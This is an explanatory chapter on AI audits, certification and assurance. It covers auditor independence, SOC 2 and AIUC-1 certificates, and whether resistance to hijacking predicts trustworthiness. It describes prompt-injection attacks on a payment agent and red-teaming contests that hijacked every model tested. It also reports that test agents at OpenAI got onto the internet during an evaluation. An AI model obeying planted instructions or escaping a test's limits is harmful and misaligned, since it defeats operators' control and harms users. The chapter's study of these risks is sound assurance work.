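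Government evaluators would partly address the complaint about permission, since a company could not make them leave. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Relying on private auditors makes their independence much more important.

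### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company, even if the fee for this year's work doesn't depend on the result, because the company also decides whom to hire next year. The company can also commission several audits and pick one that it passed, and that pass is much weaker evidence than it appears.

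The standard warning is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and similar work, so Andersen stood to lose more than its audit fees if it upset Enron. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, kept objecting to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

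Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard to show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron doesn't fit that description very well, because the $52 million it paid Arthur Andersen was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The pressure fell on the partner in charge of the account and his colleagues in the Houston office, who relied heavily on Enron as a client. A rule based only on the whole firm's revenue would not have detected that dependence.

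In finance, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If one specialist firm audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, for equal fees and with no other clients, each company would supply about 17% of the firm's revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors should also find work outside frontier AI.

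The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks probably didn't exist. The auditing firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud.

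Wirecard may be the more useful lesson for auditors of AI companies. An honest auditor can still fail if all the evidence passes through the company being audited. The firm with the payment agent avoids this by getting the access list from the bank instead of the vendor. An AI company's computing records are harder to check independently because the company often runs the servers, but a cloud provider or an electricity supplier could confirm some of them.

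METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for assessments like the one at OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000, roughly what an entire AAL-1 audit costs. METR spent the credits on the investigation, so they gave it little financial reason to favor OpenAI. METR depends more on access. Wijk and colleagues write that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

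Refusing money from AI companies isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because an auditor that needs to be invited back could still lose its access.

### Redaction and changes of employer

Companies need some power to remove secrets from a published audit. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The company limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the private version contained more than a hundred. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes.

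The report's first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is a good safeguard against abuse of redactions, because readers who can't see what is missing still know whether the investigators thought it mattered. Every redacted audit could carry such a statement, provided that the auditor writes it and the company can't edit it.

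Staff who move between auditors and AI companies create a less obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, and one who recently left may be reviewing a friend's decisions or their own. After Enron, US law barred an audit firm from keeping a client if a member of its audit team took a top financial job there without waiting a year.

AI has so few experts that long waiting periods for moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, could leave nobody to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left an AI company could handle narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they own. This is a reasonable compromise, but a narrow technical task can decide an audit's outcome,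 so readers should know who did it.

### Embedded evaluators and capture

Embedded evaluators face all these pressures every day. They eat lunch with the engineers, learn the company's reasons for each shortcut, and may come to find them convincing. Andersen had staff working in Enron's building. American bank supervisors also place examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they were watching.

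Evaluators can be captured this way without being dishonest. An evaluator may report a problem in the first week, while still an outsider, and by the second year describe it as a known issue that the team is handling.

AI companies should still let evaluators in, but the evaluators' independence needs protection. The facts that could have stopped OpenAI's test were spread among several teams, and a visitor with a list of seven questions would probably not have put them together in time. Someone other than the company should pay the evaluators, they should move to a different company after a year or two, and a colleague who never visits the company should review their findings. They also need the right to report a serious problem to someone outside without asking the company first. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, it should at least have to announce that it has done so.

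### Pooled funding, accreditation and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. The most obvious alternative is for AI companies to pay into a common fund, which an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors, who kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was often higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully,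 and the factories in that group then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the pool from that of the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether a company would notice that a model had been stolen. A randomly assigned auditor might lack the right skills, and an AI company could fairly object to showing its weights to people it had no part in choosing. One answer would be to let companies veto an auditor on security grounds, but only once or twice and with published reasons.

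Accreditation would address auditors' skills. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate for auditors, with extra endorsements for specialties. This would fill part of the gap that Desai found in the accord. But accreditation only shows that auditors can find a problem, not that they will report it when a client objects. It wouldn't have helped much with Enron, whose auditor, Andersen, was one of the most respected accounting firms in the world.

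For that reason, the most valuable of these remedies is probably an overseer of auditors. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, this body could repeat part of every audit, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also plant a known flaw in a test system and see which auditors find it. This would show how often audits pass unsound systems, which is currently unknown.

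A board that oversees auditors can also come under the influence of the firms it oversees, or reward paperwork over judgment. Financial auditing still has conflicts of interest after decades of reform, and the public still expects an audit to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less. If the board publishes its inspections, outsiders at least have a way to notice when it has become too lenient.

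### Internal audit

The accord's second layer is a team that checks the company's controls from inside, similar to the assurance teams that Grzelak and colleagues describe at Google. Internal auditors have advantages that outsiders can't match, because they know the systems, they are present all year, and the company has less to keep secret from them.

Internal auditors can find problems that outside auditors miss. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting with a small team that worked partly at night to avoid notice. The company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed it.

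Brundage and colleagues don't accept internal audits as a substitute for outside ones, because an internal team still belongs to the company even if it is independent of the product managers. Cooper succeeded partly because she could bypass the finance chief and take her findings to a committee of the board. Under the accord, AI companies should have a committee like that. If OpenAI's internal auditors had reported to one in June, someone outside the chain of command might have asked why a test was still running after its agents had got onto the internet.

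An outside auditor can find out who can dismiss a vendor's head of internal audit, how often the head meets the board without executives in the room, and what happened to the last three serious problems the internal audit team reported. These facts help customers judge whether the team is willing to challenge management, which they can't check directly.

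## Certificates, standards and public trust

Most firms that buy a payment agent will never question the vendor's auditors or read their reports. They will see a badge on the vendor's website and perhaps get a copy of a certificate, a public statement that an assessor found a product or organisation to meet a standard. This is efficient because one examination can serve thousands of customers, but two identical badges can stand for very different examinations.

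### What a buyer learns from a badge

Business customers in the United States often ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. The software company OneMeta has one that covers a single product for three months in 2024. The auditor found cases, called exceptions, where a control didn't work as the company had described. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has one that covers 185 services for a full year, according to its *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*. Both companies can truthfully say they have a SOC 2 report, so that claim alone doesn't show how much was audited or whether the controls worked.

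A buyer who won't read the report should at least find out who the assessor was, which product and version they examined, and over what period. The badge usually shows none of this. Suppose the payment agent's vendor also sells payroll software, and the assessor examined only the payroll software. The badge on the company's home page is genuine, but it has no bearing on whether a thief can get the agent to pay him. Desai warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

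### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Three standards matter most for a product like the payment agent. SOC 2 belongs to the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this standard with the other two from a security executive's point of view.

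| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | Controls over a system that the vendor describes | The organisation's policies, risk assessments and responsibilities for AI | More than 50 controls on an AI agent, plus attacks on the agent |
| Who examines it | Licensed accountants | Accredited certification bodies | AIUC runs the attacks, and an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the other evidence |
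| How often | Usually once a year | A full audit every three years, with smaller yearly checks | A yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter |
| What it leaves out | Risks specific to agents, and anything outside the vendor's description | Whether a particular agent resists attack | Any agent, tool or data flow that the vendor leaves out of scope |

A SOC 2 examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. The vendor of the payment agent could therefore leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. A customer would probably care about that, since it includes paying the right amount. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

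A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the auditor assumes customers will operate themselves. For the payment agent, one of these might be deciding which staff can edit the list of approved suppliers. A firm that never reads the report may not know that the auditor's conclusion depends on a control the firm isn't operating.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the vendor has assessed the risk of prompt injection, made somebody responsible for it and reviews it regularly. A vendor could do all this and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in white text in an email. The standard does have a more developed system for checking the assessors. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

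The argument for examining management is that well-run organisations build better systems, which is plausible. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both how an organisation built a system and how the system performs. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They call the link between good process and good results "widely accepted", but they don't claim to have shown that good process causes good results, which would take long studies across several fields.

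AIUC-1 is the certificate most relevant to the firm's main worry because it includes tests for prompt injection. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its products, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Only some of those tests were attempts to hijack the agent, since they also covered other risks, including made-up answers and unsafe content. The certificate applies only to aIQ Capture, not to KPMG's other AI tools.

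### AIUC's several roles

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, AIUC's staff also help clients fix gaps in their policies and technology before testing. Schellman only assesses clients and does not help them fix gaps. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

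AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a fair point, but the strength of that incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose a client pays AIUC $50,000 a year and will leave if it fails a test. If letting the client pass raises the chance of a $1 million claim by two percentage points, the expected cost to AIUC is $20,000, which is less than the fee it would lose by being strict. If the possible claim is $10 million, the expected cost rises to $200,000, and AIUC is better off losing the client. The incentive is also weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, or if the harm falls on people with no policy.

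The vendor also has some control over the result, because the standard does not define an AI agent and each vendor can choose what it submits for certification. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the payment agent's certificate covers a version that only reads invoices, it is of little use to a firm whose version can also send mail.

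The AIUC-1 standard is gaining recognition. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, added it to its public registry of providers' security credentials. This makes certificates easier to find and confirm but doesn't make the tests stricter.

### Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests. Desai calls it a promising step, though her firm, Schellman, stands to gain from it. The product is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

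The pairing makes sense because the two examinations cover different weaknesses. A SOC 2 accountant can check which of the vendor's staff can change the payment agent, and AIUC's testers can check whether an email can hijack it. But something important can be outside the scope of both examinations. If the accountant examines the vendor's servers and the testers attack the model, nobody may check whether the agent can edit the approved list.

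Quarterly retesting reduces the problem of old evidence. In the earlier example of monthly updates, the firm's confidence fell from 93% to 65% over a year. With quarterly tests, it would fall only to about 85% before the next one. Zeltser points out that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so the buyer has to ask for the quarterly results.

SOC 2 may also begin to cover some of these risks by itself. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes proposed AICPA criteria that mention prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model monitoring. Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, although auditors could adopt them early. The additions are "points of focus", which guide an auditor's judgment and are not a checklist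 that every vendor must satisfy, so a buyer who sees a SOC 2 badge in 2028 will still have to ask whether anyone tested for prompt injection.

### Whether certified products are more secure

No certificate for AI agents is old enough to have a useful record. The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, has been in use since around 2000, and its record is mixed. Certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high assurance levels.

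One of the worst security failures in certified products was ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017. Certified security chips made by Infineon used a faulty program to generate encryption keys, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the matching public ones. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

Two of the people who discovered ROCA later worked on *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023), which collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched them to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Its program compares the name on each certificate with the product names in the database, and accepts a match only if the vendor is the same and the version numbers agree. Experts checked samples of the matches and found nearly 90% were correct.

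The study found that certain security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This can help people choose between certified products or decide which requirements to keep in a standard. It doesn't show that certification makes products safer, because the study compared only certified products. Known vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure of security. Researchers spend more time on popular products, so an obscure product may have no known vulnerabilities only because nobody has looked for them.

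Janovsky and colleagues also describe earlier work showing how much a certificate can depend on the assumptions behind it. One evaluation gave a version of Windows a fairly high level, EAL4, but assumed that its users were non-hostile and well managed. A company that connected those computers to the internet no longer met that assumption. Even the mathematical verification required at the highest levels covers only a product's specification, not the code that implements it.

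Insurance records offer a more direct test of whether security controls prevent harm. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later cyber claims. Organisations that used automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were about six times less likely to have an incident. Those that required multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for all important access were only 1.4 times less likely.

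This study observed companies without assigning controls to them, so other factors could explain the differences. A company that hardens its servers automatically probably has good engineers who do many other things well. The clients filled in the questionnaires themselves, often while seeking insurance, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. If many firms that claimed to use multifactor authentication everywhere had missed a few accounts, the study would understate the benefit of using it everywhere.

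A Microsoft study from the same year, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, looked at individual accounts and estimated that the same control cut the risk of compromise by about 99%. Both results can be right, because an organisation has many accounts and many other ways in, so a control that protects nearly every account it covers may do little to reduce the organisation's overall risk. This gives buyers a reason to prefer certificates based on tests of whether a control covers everything over certificates that confirm it exists.

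### When a seal attracts the wrong sellers

Most certificates are voluntary, so the companies that seek them may differ from those that don't. Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, documents a clear case of it.

Edelman studied TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. He judged sites' trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested their downloads for unwanted programs and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so a visitor would have done better, on average, to avoid sites with the seal. The difference remained when he compared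 only complex commercial sites.

TRUSTe's seal mainly covered a site's privacy practices, so a site could meet the requirements and still send a lot of spam. This partly excuses TRUSTe, but it doesn't justify visitors' taking the seal as a sign that a site was safe. Almost 95% of the certified sites were fine, so the seal was also only weak evidence that a site was unsafe.

Suppose 1,000 honest vendors and 100 crooked ones sell payment agents. Most of the honest vendors win customers through their reputations, and only 10% apply for a certification seal. The crooked ones have no good reputation, so 30% apply. If the assessor passes every applicant, 100 honest and 30 crooked vendors get the seal. About 23% of certified vendors are then crooked, compared with 7% of uncertified ones.

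If the assessor instead turns away 90% of the crooked applicants, only 3 of them get the seal. Now 3% of certified vendors are crooked, compared with 10% of the rest. In general, a seal is a bad sign when

(chance that a crooked vendor applies) × (chance that it passes) > (chance that an honest vendor applies) × (chance that it passes)

Here dishonest vendors are three times as likely to apply as honest ones. An assessor who passes every honest applicant must therefore reject more than two-thirds of the dishonest ones for the seal to be evidence of honesty.

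Edelman's data fit this explanation. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau's online programme, which was stricter than TRUSTe's, were slightly more likely than others to be trustworthy. TRUSTe's checks were lax for years. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had skipped its promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled.

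AI certificates could go the same way, because a new vendor with no customers has the most to gain from one. If large buyers demanded a certificate from every vendor, honest vendors would have to apply too, and the selection problem would mostly disappear. But if every vendor passed, buyers would learn nothing from the certificate. Certifiers could help by publishing how many applicants fail, though a high pass rate might also mean that vendors prepared well.

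### Stated trust and actual behaviour

The largest recent survey on trust in AI, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), came from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. About four in five said they would be more willing if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as human oversight, reliability monitoring, international standards and independent checks.

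KPMG sells AI assurance, which is one reason to treat the survey's findings with caution. A more ordinary reason is that it is easy to agree that an independent check would be reassuring, and few people would say they'd trust a system less after someone had checked it. People's behaviour can differ from such answers. In the same survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

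Experiments with labels give less uniform results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A label raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well a model performs.

*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This may explain some of the difference between the studies, and it suggests that a badge from an unknown start-up will do little for ordinary users until they have reason to trust the start-up.

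Both experiments measured what people reported. Online shopping provides better evidence on behaviour. In *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013), Koray Özpolat and colleagues analysed data from a randomised field experiment, covering more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers. Shoppers who saw a seal were more likely to complete a purchase, and the effect was larger for small retailers and new shoppers.

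Seals can change how people spend their money, at least outside AI. But they seem to work best for the sellers that shoppers know least about, and those sellers also have the strongest reason to buy a seal they don't deserve.

Higher trust is an improvement only if it goes to systems that deserve it. Suppose 100 firms consider a sound payment agent and another 100 consider an unsound one that a thief can control. Without labels, half of each group buys. If a lenient label goes on both agents and raises sales to 60 each, trust rises, but ten more firms have the unsound agent. A strict label, which only the sound agent earns, might raise its sales to 70 and cut the other's to 30. Total trust, measured by sales, is then the same as without labels, but 20 fewer firms have the unsound agent.

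A useful experiment on AI labels would vary both the quality of the systems and whether they carry a label, and count how often people choose the better system. A regulator should prefer a strict label to a lenient one, even if it lowers overall trust in AI, while a company that wants more customers might be satisfied with either.

### Continuous evidence instead of yearly certificates

Even a strict certificate goes out of date when the vendor changes the agent. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional document-based audits can't keep up with agents that companies create and change quickly. They propose using software to continuously update a signal of trustworthiness. They base this on cybersecurity, where many companies have moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their controls.

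The framework breaks a broad promise into smaller claims, links each claim to a control, and runs tests that either pass or fail. Software then combines the results for each claim into a result for the system, and then into one for the organisation. For the payment agent, a program could try every night to pay an account that isn't on the approved list and confirm that the guard program blocks the payment. Another could compare the bank's access list with the previous day's. If either test fails, so does the claim that a thief can't get paid, and the firm finds out the next morning.

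This would be a real improvement for controls that a machine can test. It works less well for matters of judgment, such as whether the vendor's managers take warnings seriously. A pass-or-fail result also omits severity unless someone adds it, so a late training course and a stolen bank password can look alike.

False alarms are another difficulty. If a vendor runs 200 checks a night and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will occur on about 18% of nights. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week may become careless about a real one. If the vendor both runs the tests and controls how the results are displayed, it can also drop a test that keeps failing. An outsider should choose at least some of the tests and receive the results directly.

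Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached the "posture-ready" level on the same benchmark, but this is weak evidence because they designed both the framework and the benchmark. They also mapped Australian government guidance on AI to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which shows how the method works in practice but not whether it prevents incidents.

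Automated evidence probably won't replace auditors, but it could free them for better work. If they don't have to confirm by hand that 200 controls ran last night, they have more time to assess whether those are the right controls.

### The UK's assurance roadmap

Buyers need people who can judge the evidence, whatever form it takes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a British plan to develop a profession of AI assurers. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurers need and work out what information companies should give them. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

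The roadmap counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that the contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent assurance firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

The government's website labels the plan as a publication of the Starmer Labour government of 2024 to 2026. The label doesn't mean the plan has been withdrawn, but the present government may not be committed to it. A firm choosing an assurer today cannot assume that the roadmap has produced a recognised qualification.

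Starting with the assessors is sensible while standards for AI products are still changing, because a competent person can notice a risk that last year's standard omits. But a voluntary code that anyone can sign has the same weakness as TRUSTe's seal, since it would appeal most to assurers who lack a good reputation. To avoid this, the profession would have to check its members' work and expel some of them, which would be awkward for a government that also hopes the industry will grow more than eighteenfold.

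## Whether good security predicts trustworthy AI in general

A buyer who sees a strict security certificate may conclude that the vendor is careful about everything else too. On this view, a company's ability to keep thieves from taking over its payment agent is some evidence that the agent is also accurate, fair and honest.

The claim that good security predicts trustworthy AI comes in three versions, which need different evidence. The first is that security is a precondition for trust, because nobody can rely on any claim about a system that an attacker can alter. The second is that security is evidence of a developer's skill, since resisting attackers is one case of getting a model to keep a rule under pressure. The third is that security is evidence of a company's character, because security failures are embarrassing and how the company reports them may show how it handles other bad news.

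### Security as a precondition

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) argues that security has to come before safety, transparency and accountability. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data or feed it crafted inputs can undo a developer's careful training of the model to respect human values. Security also protects the logs that people need to hold anyone to account.

This is right about the payment agent, whose accuracy figures mean nothing once someone has swapped the model.

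But a precondition can be a poor predictor. Imagine 100 payment agents, of which 40 are secure and 10 are trustworthy in every respect. If trustworthiness requires security, all 10 are among the 40. Learning that an agent is insecure rules it out, while learning that it is secure raises the chance that it is trustworthy from 10% to only 25%. In general,

P(trustworthy | secure) = P(trustworthy) ÷ P(secure)

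so good security tells a buyer less as it becomes more common. If 90 of the 100 agents were secure, the chance would rise from 10% to about 11%. Tallam surveys many attacks and defences but gives no data on whether better-secured systems turn out to be safer.

Taken literally, the precondition would also disqualify every leading AI agent. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that attackers hijacked all 13 models in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It makes more sense to ask which changes would make each claim about a system false, and whether anything prevents those changes. A thief who copies the model weights may do great harm, but the firm's agent will read invoices as accurately as before. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but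 a firm that uses one can still check a fingerprint to confirm that it is running the version it tested.

Tallam also proposes working on security first and safety next, but that order doesn't follow from the precondition. A vendor could spend two years securing its agent and only then discover that the agent is useless because it can't read handwritten invoices.

### Safety and security as separate properties

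In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental errors. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, the recipient needs a code that depends on a secret key.

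The analogy supports the proving-ground claim slightly more than the rest of the paper does, because the keyed code detects accidental errors as well as deliberate changes. But a false message also passes the check if it arrives unaltered.

Security protects the operator's policy whether the policy is good or bad. If the vendor sets the payment agent to pay small suppliers 60 days late and large ones on time, a secure agent will do so reliably, and attackers won't be able to change that. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that protects its data from theft but is biased. Like NIST, they conclude that neither security nor fairness can make up for a lack of the other.

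They also think the dependence runs both ways. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it, so poor security can cause a safety failure. A model that is too trusting because of how its developer trained it is also easier to hijack. The two can also conflict, since training a model against attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

Adversaries look for security failures but not for most other kinds. When a thief exploits a firm's AI agent, the firm eventually notices that money is missing. But if the agent pays small suppliers late, nobody profits from discovering it, and each supplier sees only its own invoices, so the unfairness could last for years without a complaint.

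Rare failures matter more when there is an adversary. A thief who finds one phrasing that fools an AI system that processes invoices can keep reusing it, while an occasional misreading of an honest invoice costs the firm little. A developer can therefore be good at reducing average errors and bad at preventing attacks, or the reverse.

### Security as a sample of skill

An agent that ignores instructions in a thief's email is keeping a rule under pressure. Honesty also takes some resistance to pressure, for example when a model has to admit ignorance to a user who clearly wants an answer. The rule against following strangers' instructions is fairly clear, and developers have thousands of known attacks to train against. A developer who can't get a model to keep that rule seems unlikely to do better with vaguer ones.

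The argument applies only to security that comes from the model's own resistance. The guard program enforces the payment rule whatever the model does, so the firm can have excellent security without learning anything about the developer's skill with models.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators put the Chinese model in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each kind of task, they used the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none of these ever hijacked the model. It also resisted an automated attacker that adapted to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models.

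The same model answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which evaluators asked it to build working attacks on software. So the model resisted strangers' instructions without reliably refusing dangerous requests. Its compliance with these tasks would be evidence about the skill of its developer, Z.ai, only if Z.ai had tried to teach it to refuse them, and the results can't show whether Z.ai did.

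Its successor, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This doesn't contradict CAISI's result, because GLM-5.3 is a different model. But it points to a problem with treating hijacking tests as evidence of obedience, since an agent that is bad at following anyone's instructions will also be bad at following an attacker's.

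Incompetence can have the same effect. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, includes the following results for Gemma-3-27B-IT and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| | Gemma-3-27B-IT | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack, according to an AI judge | 72.5% | 17.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded, according to an AI judge | 13.8% | 16.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded, according to fixed checks | 9.8% | 7.5% |

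GPT-3.5-Turbo looks slightly less secure by one measure and slightly more secure by the other, although it is far worse at completing tasks. An agent that can barely complete the user's task may also fail to complete an attacker's.

### Hijacking rates and guessing rates

The obvious way to test the claim about skill is to check whether models that resist hijacking are also more honest. One measure related to honesty comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks models factual questions across many fields. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partly or declined to answer. The rate measures roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

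The autumn 2026 rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

These figures can't be matched model by model with the headline results from Gray Swan's prompt injection contest in November. OpenAI makes both GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to hijack in that contest, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses more than half the time, but two different models from one developer don't establish a trend.

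A more secure model doesn't always guess less, as two older Claude models show. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to hijack of the models that Dziemian and colleagues tested, yet it guessed on 58% of the questions it couldn't answer in Artificial Analysis' late-2025 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which attackers hijacked more often, guessed on only 26%. A single pair can't show whether more secure models usually guess less.

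Even a full comparison of the 24 models in Gray Swan's November contest would be a fairly weak test. With 24 independent observations, researchers would normally need a correlation above about 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), to rule out chance. But models from one developer share training methods and weaknesses. If the 24 models came from ten developers, and each developer's models behaved alike, there would be only ten independent observations, and the correlation would have to be above 0.63. Reliably detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 independent models, which is more than the industry has.

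The guessing rate is also an imperfect measure of honesty. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it answered about 12% wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, and that 57% is its guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of only 8%. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would give about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and decline or only partly answer most of the rest. Few firms would prefer it to Claude Fable 5.2, despite its lower guessing rate. Guessing is also different from lying, and a model could score well on this measure and still falsely report that it had paid an invoice.

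Researchers could get better data by testing the same model versions, at the same settings, for both resistance to hijacking and several kinds of honesty. They would also have to account for general ability, which might improve both scores even if the two traits are otherwise unrelated. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between ability and resistance to hijacking, so ability may not affect the comparison much.

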